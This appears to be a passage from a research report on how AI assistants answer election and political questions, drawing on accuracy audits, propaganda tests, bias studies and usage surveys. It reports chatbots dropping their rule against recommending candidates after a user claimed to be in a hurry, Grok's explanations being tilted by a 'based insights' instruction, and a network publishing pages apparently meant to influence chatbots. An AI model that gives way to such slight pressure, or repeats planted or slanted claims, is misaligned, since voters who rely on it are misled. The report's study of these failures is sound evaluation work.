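| Dewey Square Group, voting questions (Gardner) | Could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline | 5.9% |
| | Inaccurate or outdated | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, election questions (Bloomberg) | At least one factual error | 36% |
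| | Poor accuracy, bias or poor choice of sources | 90% |

When the same definitions are used, the first two audits give fairly similar figures, 12% and 13.9%, although they tested different products with different questions. Forum AI's figures are higher partly because it used a stricter rule. If an answer contains 20 claims and each is 98% likely to be right, about a third of answers will contain at least one error. Longer answers do worse under this rule even if each claim is just as reliable.

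How an audit counts refusals matters as much as how strictly it grades answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots every year on false claims in the news. The Decoder reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated such claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, because web search let them answer questions about recent events. The remaining answers, about 51% in 2024 and 65% in 2025, must have corrected the false claim. The failure rate therefore nearly doubled if only false answers count as failures, but fell from 49% to 35% if refusals count too.

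Lin and Blachez (2026) made a similar choice in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, counting refusals as failures. They found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap arose because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. It makes sense to report refusals and false answers separately, because a refusal leaves the user without a correction but doesn't create a false belief.

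### Who asks and who grades

Auditors often ask leading questions, which presuppose a false claim, to see whether the assistant will accept it. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked five leading questions per state about well-known controversies, such as noncitizen voting and the security of voting machines. These questions did not produce the worst results, even though assistants readily agree with users. The six models mostly rejected the false claims, and none endorsed them in more than 4% of English answers (two out of 50). Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark hedged more often, in 18% and 22% of answers.

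The models had more trouble with plain questions about voting than with loaded ones about fraud. One likely reason is that journalists have repeatedly debunked well-known fraud claims, while a state's current voting rules may appear only on one official page that recently changed.

The choice of graders can also affect the result. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources were the most common (31% of answers), and 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. Journalists know the stories well, but they may hold an answer to the standards of a published article, and their employers compete with assistants for readers. De la Fuente and colleagues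 used a language model to grade the replies to leading questions. They checked 5% of its grades by hand and judged between 92% and 100% of those correct.

Companies object most often to how auditors reach the assistant. Sending questions through an API, the connection that software developers use, is much faster than typing them into an app, but the app may add safeguards that the API lacks. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* quotes a Meta spokesperson who called an earlier audit "meaningless" for this reason. Proof News replied that many apps and websites are built on these APIs, so voters may unknowingly get the same answers there.

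Most auditors also use accounts with no stored profile or earlier conversations, although a profile can make an assistant more likely to agree with the user. States United's *AI and Elections* is an exception. In early 2026 it tested Google's AI both in a private browsing session and from an account with a history of visiting websites skeptical of elections.

### Voting information before the 2026 midterms

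The audits before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, found large differences between assistants. The table gives de la Fuente and colleagues' results for their 15 ordinary questions per state.

| Model | Accurate and complete answers in English | Drop in Spanish, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | more than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 10 |
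| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 64% | more than 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | more than 20 |

Each English percentage is based on 150 answers. GPT-5.5 beat Gemini by about eight answers, which could be due to chance, but its lead over the other four models is too large to be explained that way. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day, and DeepSeek relied on information from past elections in 20% of its English answers. The researchers deliberately picked states with recent changes or lawsuits over voting rules, so the models would probably do better in an average state.

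In a larger audit, Dewey Square Group had collected 151,872 answers from seven products about 63 close races by late October, using questions suggested by Google's autocomplete. According to Gardner, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about one in three of its answers about voting in an October sample, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products contributed equally to the 13.9% average error rate, the other four (Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features) averaged about 7%.

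In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which cites NPR's coverage of the study. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used an API. Innovating for the Public Good said its internal comparison found Claude's API and web answers similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions.

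Both audits found that assistants did worse in Spanish than in English. Across the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, but only 55% of Spanish answers were. In the Dewey Square study, 32% of voting questions in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Translation may be part of the problem, and so may a shortage of official pages in Spanish, since only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish.

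The Washington Post gave assistants a harder task, requesting voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analyzes more than 3,000 of these guides. In 48% of cases, the assistant did not say which congressional district the address was in, and when it did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. Overall, about 41% of the guides named the right district and 11% named the wrong one.

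Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, called this a "nearly 48-percent error rate", which conflates omissions with wrong answers. The distinction also changes the assistants' ranking. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named a wrong district least often, but only because they usually named none. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. Because the newspaper covered every county, sparsely populated ones probably counted as much as big cities, so the figures do not show how often a typical voter would get a wrong district.

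Some guides listed races that did not exist. ChatGPT added a Senate seat in Missouri that was not up for election, and Claude listed a candidate for Wyoming state treasurer as running for the US Senate. Amazon said it had identified the cause of Alexa's errors and paused its voter guides. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to a partnership with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information, but Schaul and Duncan found that the partnership had not prevented serious errors.

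These failures also occur outside American elections and in older models. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* cites research in which chatbots answered 34% of questions wrongly before a May 2026 election in Scotland. In the United States, CyberScoop reports that States United found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI and 8.2% of answers from ChatGPT in 2025.

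### Refusals that give way

NPR also tested whether assistants would tell people whom to vote for. McQue (2026) reported the results the day before the election in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The test used New York races and three invented voters: a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend anyone. Bot Mutiny reports that NPR got past most refusals by telling the chatbot that the user was in a hurry. Within two or three prompts, Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. Gemini kept declining, and none of the five gave a list to the independent.

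OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said Claude's lists answered the criteria in the prompts. That is at least partly accurate, since a voter who cares most about abortion rights can reasonably ask which candidates support them. The bigger problem is inconsistency, because if an assistant has a rule against recommending candidates but stops following it after slight pressure, only people who follow up get recommendations.

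An audit that asks each question once would have recorded five refusals and missed all of this. Most users have conversations with assistants, so single-question audits may understate both the errors an assistant makes and its ability to correct them.

### Foreign propaganda

Assistants did better on foreign propaganda than many researchers had feared. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) examined how six chatbots with web access responded to 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Journalists working with NewsGuard wrote a neutral and a leading question about each story and put all 30 questions to the chatbots in mid-July. They put the same questions to four search engines, three of which also showed AI summaries above their results.

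One of the stories blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot pointed out that the premise was wrong. Across all 30 questions, the chatbots debunked the false story roughly three-quarters of the time.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it never challenged the false story, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often, even though this rule favored search engines. A search engine passed if its first page had one good link, even if most people would have clicked on something else.

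AI summaries failed to debunk false stories more often than the ordinary links below them did. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, Bing's failed to most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on few answers. Because the test covered only 15 stories, small differences between products are unreliable.

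Google said that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers offered useful context and links. Some answers were mixed. Asked about a false report that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as successful debunks, and the researcher Morgan Wack doubted that a caveat so far down does much good.

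The links in an answer can also give readers false reassurance. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study that found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reached a less favorable conclusion in August 2026. It asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and some repeated misinformation even after the charity had published a correction (Full Fact, 2026). Publishing a fact-check evidently does not prevent this if the assistant does not find it or gives it too little weight.

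### Data voids and planted pages

A data void is a topic on which little reliable information exists. Data voids matter most for assistants with retrieval, which base their answers largely on the few pages a search returns. If someone has just invented a story, the only pages that mention it may be the ones spreading it, so even a search that works properly can return only false claims.

False information can get into assistants' answers without anyone intending it. Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors in the voter guides to small websites, many of them apparently written by AI. One listed a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the mistake. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. For a little-known local race, an AI-written page can be the best match for the question, so an assistant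 can end up repeating another AI system's mistake.

Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard accused a Moscow-based network called Pravda of publishing falsehoods mainly to influence chatbots rather than human readers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. An assistant could retrieve such articles through a search, or developers could include them in the web data they use to train a model.

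Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In a small audit of four chatbots, they found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly where better sources were scarce. They concluded that the references reflected gaps in reliable coverage, and they saw little evidence that the network had manipulated the models.

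The two sides disagree more about the cause than about the facts. Both descriptions can apply to the same answer, because someone who floods a neglected topic with articles is exploiting a void. Looking at topics with plenty of good coverage can distinguish the two explanations. If volume alone is enough, the network's claims should appear in answers on those topics too.

The evidence so far suggests that voids are important. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did, which suggests that assistants are not especially prone to citing them. Wack's own research found that AI tools are wrong more often where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse, and that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. But Claude's failed answers in the NPR test cited state-aligned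 sources more often than its successful ones did. Those sources may have misled the model, or it may have found no others.

Assistants can answer the same question well or badly depending on how they treat the sources they find. China-friendly outlets had greatly exaggerated the number of people who signed a petition against Taiwan's president. ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard reports that Copilot instead cited an article supporting the claim from one of a network of 13 fake news sites. Since both assistants can search the web, evaluating sources better could prevent some errors even where reliable information is still scarce.

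Governments can also influence answers through censorship, which removes criticism from the text that models learn from. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favorable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

American campaigns have begun to take an interest in this, though NOTUS found that many strategists did not consider it urgent. The sources that assistants cite suggest where campaigns would direct their efforts to influence answers. In the Dewey Square study, campaign websites supplied only 4.6% of all citations, compared with 17% for local and regional news and 10.8% for national news. When the questions repeated attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4% of citations and local news rose to 31%, while partisan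 outlets accounted for 8.3%. Propagandists therefore have reason to make their sites look like local newspapers, and Bot Mutiny points to reports that ChatGPT cited sites that pose as local news and promote Democratic candidates for the House.

### Political slant

An answer can be accurate and still favor one side through the arguments it includes. In June 2026, The Washington Post tested models by having them answer political questions in 30 words. It used a method from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who had written more than two dozen questions that people might ask a chatbot. Sean Westwood, who directs the Dartmouth lab, said the tools do not on average give a neutral picture of policy debates. Earlier academic studies also found that models tend to favor left-leaning positions.

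Grok's measured political lean depends heavily on the test. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions* reports that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than other assistants but still presented left-leaning arguments more often. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that in Forum AI's audit, Grok's biased answers leaned mainly right, while those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left. A 30-word limit may also force a model to choose a side on a question that it would treat evenly in a longer answer.

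A 2026 Financial Times analysis concluded instead that assistants draw users toward moderate, expert-aligned views. This is compatible with tests that find a lean to the left, since a moderately left-leaning assistant would still pull users at both extremes toward the center. If most experts on a question agree with one party, a test that treats the midpoint between the parties as neutral will count an answer that follows the experts as slanted. Whether following them is a fault depends on the question. Experts can say what a higher minimum wage does to employment, but they have no special authority on how much unemployment would be acceptable in return for higher pay.

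### Bias in editing and explaining posts

When people use an assistant to polish a post, it may slant the opinion in the post without being asked. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured this slant in nine language models, eight of them freely downloadable, and then used a mathematical model to show how it could spread. They had the language models write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. Software scored the opinion in each text before and after.

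The edits leaned in similar directions across model families. For example, they tended to favor gun control and oppose atheism. A model's edits tended to lean the same way as the opinions it gave when asked directly, but the correlation was only moderate (0.41). On atheism the two conflicted, since the models gave favorable opinions of it but edited posts against it. An audit that only asks a model for its opinions could therefore miss how its edits shift the opinions in other people's posts.

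Some of the shift may have little to do with politics. Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts about both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump more favorable, as it did for every other topic except atheism. A general habit of writing more positively would produce that pattern, but it would still matter on a topic such as abortion, where a more positive tone helps one side.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited "Explain this post", a button on the social network X that has Grok add context to other people's posts. They took 39 posts in favor of abortion rights and 39 against, and gave them to Grok 4.1 Fast with the instructions that X had published for the feature. They ran each post five times, and each reply made three claims, for a total of 1,170. They then used another model, GPT-5.4, to classify each claim by the side it supported.

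Grok supported posts on both sides of the abortion debate more often than it contradicted them. Its claims supported the post's position about 24 percentage points more often when the post opposed abortion than when it favored abortion rights (95% interval 9 to 38). Grok contradicted the post's position 10% of the time when the post favored abortion rights and 4% of the time when it opposed abortion.

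The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Only one had a clear effect on the bias, an instruction for Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of others' approval). Adding this guideline to the other three increased the gap in support by about 20 points, and without it there was no statistically significant bias.

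GPT-5.4 might have its own slant, which would make the size of the original gap uncertain. But it graded the answers both with and without the guideline, so a constant slant could not explain why the gap changed. The audit covers only 78 posts on one topic, and it reproduced the feature through an API. It is still unusually informative because it identifies a cause, while most audits can show only that an answer leans. A sentence that names no party or issue tilted the explanations on abortion. The company could remove that sentence quickly, just as changes by xAI quickly altered Grok's behavior in 2025.

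### From a graded answer to a belief

Companies often fix the answers that auditors show them. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing had failed, those questions no longer produced an AI summary, and Google said it had updated some answers. These fixes help users, but an audit that repeated the same questions a year later would exaggerate how much the product had improved. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for continuous monitoring, which would work best with new questions each time.

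Average failure rates also do not show whether different assistants fail on the same questions. De la Fuente and colleagues offer their full data to other researchers, who could check this for 150 questions in each language.

No audit measures what people believe after reading an answer. A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting, but it does no harm to people who have already registered or who follow the link to the state's website. Most of the voter guides advised people to check with official sources, but usually below hundreds of words of confident text. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told Schaul and Duncan that such disclaimers have limited effect.

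The harm depends on how many people ask, how often the answer is wrong, how many believe it and how many then act on it. Suppose a million people ask how to vote, 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, and one in ten of the people who get such an answer acts on it without checking. About 5,900 people would then be at risk of a mistake such as missing a deadline. If the share who acted without checking were half instead of one in ten, 29,500 people would be at risk. Of these figures, audits provide only the 5.9%. To measure how many people act on misleading answers, researchers would have to give voters real answers, both right and wrong, and record what they believe and do afterwards.

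## Conversation records and surveys of political use

Researchers read records of conversations and survey the public to find out how many people ask assistants about politics and what they ask. A survey can represent a whole country, but the records contain little information about who the users were.

### What people ask about politics

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, searched for political content in 4.30 million public conversations held between 2023 and 2025, mostly with versions of ChatGPT. GPT-4.1 mini classified only the users' messages. Zu defined politics broadly, to include courts, taxes, immigration and government services as well as elections and parties, and counted a conversation as political if at least one message was.

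By this definition, 3.9% of the conversations were political. Users wanted information or an explanation in 64.7% of the political messages, help with writing in 13.0%, and a document summarized, translated or otherwise processed in 11.8%. They stated or argued an opinion in only 9.4%.

In WildChat, the largest collection, only 4.8% of the political conversations were about elections, or about one in 600 of all conversations. Government services came up almost four times as often. Wrong answers about benefit forms or immigration rules may therefore be more common than wrong answers about candidates. Most audits of political answers, however, have focused on elections and news.

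Zu had people classify 3,000 of the messages, and they agreed with GPT-4.1 mini on 85%. The model labeled more messages political than the people did (1,543 compared with 1,287), so the 3.9% estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Zu classified only what users wrote, so the study cannot show how many users received a false answer.

The political share of WildChat conversations ranged from 2.3% in North America to 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa, and it was somewhat higher in authoritarian countries (4.0%) than in democratic ones (3.1%). Assistants may matter more where reliable information is scarce or censored. But where few people have access to an assistant, those who do may be unusually interested in politics, and the records are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

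### How the 2024 election result changed conversations

Zu also tested whether a major political event changes how people talk to assistants. The Associated Press announced Donald Trump's victory on November 6, 2024. People knew the election date in advance but not the result, so Zu compared WildChat conversations from shortly before and after the announcement. A sudden change in the conversations at that point would suggest that the result caused it. Conversations outside the United States served as a check, because a change in ChatGPT or an error in the classification would probably have affected them too.

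The share of conversations with political content rose by 3.9 percentage points in the United States and 1.0 point elsewhere. Among Americans' political conversations, the share in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. The positions Americans expressed also became more extreme. None of these changes in expression appeared clearly in other countries.

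Position-taking rose by about as much in Americans' conversations about other political subjects, so an increase in questions about the election does not explain the result. The estimate also stayed between 7.7 and 8.2 points when Zu used periods of 7 to 42 days around the announcement. The exact timing is less certain. Part of the change appeared when Zu moved the dividing line six hours earlier, probably because results had been coming in all night.

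However, Zu did not compare the same people's conversations before and after the election, so some of the increase could come from opinionated people who had not previously discussed politics with ChatGPT. The study also provides no evidence that the assistant made anyone more extreme, because users may have been expressing reactions to the election that they already had. Still, it suggests that sycophancy could do the most political damage just after a divisive result, when users express more opinions.

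### Why the collections do not represent all users

Zu combined three collections, and people's conversations ended up in them for different reasons.

| Collection | Whose conversations it contains | Conversations | Share with political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | People who used a public ChatGPT service and agreed to the release of their chats | 3,176,122 | 3.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat | People who tried out models on a free comparison site | 991,075 | 3.9% |
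| ShareChat | People who published a link to their conversation | 129,337 | 18.7% |

The overall figure of 3.9% mainly reflects the size of WildChat. Weighting the three collections equally would give 8.6%. Neither number is the share among all users. People who know that strangers may read their messages might not ask sensitive questions, and visitors to a comparison site may ask some questions only to test the models.

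ShareChat consists of conversations that users published, and having an audience may explain why it contains so much politics. Users took a position in 27.8% of its political conversations, compared with 8.2% of those in WildChat. Anyone who relied on conversations posted online would therefore greatly overestimate how often users argue about politics with assistants.

### What companies know about their users

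Only the companies have records of ordinary use. Zu reports that by July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. OpenAI's study of consumer conversations classified 49% of messages as asking for something such as information or advice, 40% as having ChatGPT do a task, and 11% as expressing something. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that 93% of Claude conversations produced some kind of output, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). These figures fit Zu's finding that political use is mostly practical, but they do not measure how much use is political.

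Companies can also look for rare problems that no survey would detect reliably. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of active ChatGPT users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Another 2026 study, by Anthropic, examined "disempowerment potential". According to Essig and deCastro's *Introducing CAI Currents* (2026), this includes an assistant's capacity to make a person's beliefs less accurate or shift their judgments away from their actual values.

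A transcript can show that an assistant confirmed a doubtful claim, but not whether this misled the user, who may have already believed the claim or may have stopped believing it within a week. Companies could find out by surveying users who agreed to have their answers linked to their conversations.

The companies also decide which conversations to examine, what to count as harm and what to publish. They have an interest in definitions that produce low rates of harm, although OpenAI has published mental health figures that reflect poorly on the company. Outside researchers can check these results only if a company gives them access to users' conversations, which raises privacy problems.

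### How many voters ask

Surveys can reach people whose conversations never become public. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible UK voters in the four days after the general election of July 4, 2024. Among people who used chatbots, 32% said they had used them to research current affairs and political issues before the election. That was 13% of all eligible voters. But on a separate question about where people had found political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% named AI chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search.

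The American figure two years later was no higher. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18, 2026, and 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, according to Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). However, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) reports that in May, 15% of registered voters said they planned to get political information from chatbots.

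| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues, July 2024 | Eligible UK voters | Had used a chatbot to research current affairs and political issues | 13% |
| Luettgau and colleagues, July 2024 | Eligible UK voters | Named chatbots as a source of political information | 9% |
| Caucus AI, May 2026 | Registered US voters | Planned to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
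| Van Green, October 2026 | US adults | Were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |

Differences in wording could account for much of the variation. A question about a foreign war falls under "current affairs and political issues" but not under "the 2026 elections". Someone who asked a chatbot one question about a party's tax plan might say they had used it for politics but not think of it as a source.

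The surveys also differ in timing and population. The British survey took place after the vote, but Pew's ended 16 days before Election Day, so it missed everyone who first asked a chatbot in the last two weeks. The May poll measured intentions, which people do not always carry out. Wilkins described Pew's 8% as a share of voters, but it is a share of all adults, many of whom do not vote in midterm elections.

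Fingerlakes1.com, a local news site, gives more of Pew's results in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Among people who used chatbots for election information, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked something they had heard or read elsewhere. Forty percent asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for, a use that NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) also describes. Eleven percent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults.

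If most of these users check claims they have seen elsewhere, assistants have many opportunities to correct misinformation as well as to spread it. Users' impressions are weak evidence of which happens more often. In the British survey, 87% of people who had used chatbots for political information found them accurate, but someone given a plausible but wrong date has no reason to call it inaccurate unless they later find the right one.

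Of the same people, 47% said chatbots had influenced their perspective. Forty percent reported an influence on their voting intentions, and most of those said it had encouraged them to vote. These answers may miss influence that people did not notice. In the writing experiments, few participants recognized that the suggestions were slanted.

### News from chatbots and search engines

More people get news from chatbots than ask them about an election, but the share again depends on which answers count. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 3% of US adults got news from chatbots often in August 2026, 12% sometimes and 20% rarely, so the share could be 3%, 15% or 35%. The remaining 65% never did, down from 75% a year earlier.

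Pew Research Center got different figures when it asked other questions. In February 2026, 13% of adults said they used chatbots to get news, according to its *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). But Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports that only 1% turn to a chatbot first for information about a breaking news event. Most people who get news from chatbots seem to use them alongside other sources rather than instead of them.

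The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people across the markets surveyed used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, but only 1% called them their main source. Use was highest among young people and those already very interested in news. The most common use was asking a follow-up question (42% of users), and 33% asked a chatbot how reliable a news source was.

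Press Gazette (2026) notes that the Reuters Institute's figures for the UK and the US did not rise, whereas Pew found an increase in the US. Both could be right, because the institute asks about weekly use, while most of the increase in Pew's survey came from people who get news from chatbots only sometimes or rarely.

About 9% of respondents in 27 countries used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. That means more than four in ten chatbot news users said they regularly click through. The figure for search engines was 19% of all respondents, but comparing it directly with the 4% may make chatbot users look less careful than they are, because so few respondents used chatbots for news. When chatbot users do click through, they are more likely than search users to want to verify the information. People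 may overstate both habits in a survey.

Many people also read AI-written answers without choosing to ask an assistant. In a nine-country survey by the same institute, 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine during the previous week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). In the United States, 77% of adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Most of those summaries are probably not about politics, but a survey that asks only about chatbots could miss much of the public's exposure to AI answers.

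People who use assistants for information tend to trust them. Simon reports that 75% of those who asked AI factual questions trusted the answers. But only 21% of respondents gave greater reliability as a reason for using AI, while 64% gave speed and convenience. Many users are also aware of errors. Among Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% told Pew that they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

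### Whether people become more certain

Even accurate answers could affect public debate if they made people more confident in what they already believed. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies public views of AI, asked about this in its *Global Dialogues* surveys. Its *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds in 2025, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The questions about certainty come from the seventh round, which had about 2,000 participants.

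In that round, 44.5% of users said AI made them more certain about their important beliefs, and 4.8% said it made them less certain. For social media, the figures were 38.5% and 13.9%. The larger difference was in the share who became less certain, which people were almost three times as likely to report for social media as for AI.

The Collective Intelligence Project attributes this to sycophancy, but the survey cannot establish the cause. Someone who believes vaccines are safe and reads good evidence for it should become more certain. People also use social media and assistants for different reasons, and other users on social media often disagree without being asked. To separate sycophancy from learning, researchers would need to know whether the beliefs were true and what the assistant had written about them. The gun-control experiments, which varied the chatbot's behavior at random, come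 closer to separating the two.

The sample also makes the survey better evidence that many users feel this way than of how common the feeling is worldwide. The project recruits participants through Prolific (Collective Intelligence Project, *Global Dialogues* page), so it reaches people who are online and take surveys for money. Hadfield (2026) scored how closely the seven samples matched the world's population, with 1 as a perfect match. When compared in fine demographic detail, the samples scored between 0.33 and 0.36, about 43% of the highest score possible for samples of their size.

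### An estimate of exposure to misleading voting information

Surveys and audits together allow a rough estimate of how many Americans received misleading information from chatbots about how to vote in 2026. In the Dewey Square Group audit, 5.9% of answers to voting questions could have misled a voter. In Pew's survey, 8% of adults used chatbots for election information, and 40% of them asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. Multiplying the three figures gives

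share exposed = 0.08 × 0.40 × 0.059 ≈ 0.0019

Of every million adults, about 80,000 asked a chatbot about the elections, 32,000 of them asked how to vote, and about 1,900 received an answer that could mislead them. The last figure falls to about 1,300 if both of Pew's percentages are at the bottom of their margins of error, and rises to about 2,600 if both are at the top.

Fewer people are misled than receive a misleading answer, because some do not believe it, check it or have already voted. The 1,900 is therefore an upper bound on the number misled, but only under these assumptions:

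- **Each person asks one question.** If each person asked five, and errors were independent, 26% of them would receive at least one misleading answer. The estimate would rise to about 8,400 per million adults.
- **The audit reflects real use.** Error rates differed widely between products, so the true rate depends on which ones voters choose and how they phrase their questions. Answers that leave out a required step may also mislead people without counting toward the 5.9%.
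- **The survey found everyone who asked.** Pew could not count people who first asked after October 18, and people who read an AI summary in a search engine may not have thought of it as a chatbot.
- **Errors stop with the person who asked.** Someone who tells three relatives the wrong deadline could mislead all of them.

If any of these assumptions fails, the number of people misled could exceed 1,900 per million. Even a correct count would not measure the damage that chatbots add, because some of the same people would have found outdated information through a web search, which did about as well as assistants in the UK trials. The count also leaves out voters who had heard a wrong deadline from a friend and got the right one from a chatbot.

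## Changes in online communities and language since assistants spread

When a programmer asks on a public forum why a piece of code fails, the answer also helps everyone who later searches for the same error message, whereas an answer from ChatGPT helps only the programmer. Asking in public is a little like paying into the common fund in a public goods game. It used to take little generosity, because strangers on a forum were often the quickest source of help. Now that an assistant is quicker, people have less reason to ask in public.

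### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's launch

Stack Overflow is the largest public question-and-answer site for programmers. In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the number of questions and answers posted there each week fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to estimate how much of this decline ChatGPT caused. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had trouble accessing ChatGPT because OpenAI did not offer it in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics forums, and the free version of ChatGPT was still bad at mathematics.

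This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without ChatGPT, posting would have changed by the same proportion on all five sites. For example, if Stack Overflow kept two-thirds of its posts while the other sites kept eight-ninths, its relative fall would be 25%, because two-thirds is 75% of eight-ninths. The actual estimate reached about 25% by the end of April 2023 but averaged 15% over the six months, because people took up ChatGPT gradually. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a lower bound, since some people on the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT too.

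Questions alone fell by less on average (10%, and only marginally significant), so answers must have fallen by more. Experienced users in particular cut back on answering, possibly because fewer visitors meant less recognition for a good answer. If so, an assistant can weaken cooperation even among volunteers who do not use it.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, estimated that ChatGPT also reduced visits to Stack Overflow. They combined traffic data from other popular websites to forecast how many visits Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT. By March 2023, actual visits were about a million a day, or 12%, below the forecast.

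### Other explanations for the decline

Stack Overflow was shrinking long before ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives yearly totals from Stack Overflow's public database.

| Year | New questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | −4% a year since 2016 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −15% a year since 2020 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
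| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |

If questions had kept falling by 15% a year after 2022, Stack Overflow would have received about 820,000 in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. By September 2026 it was receiving about 1,000 a month, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), down from a peak of 207,000 in March 2014. The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true decline is probably steeper.

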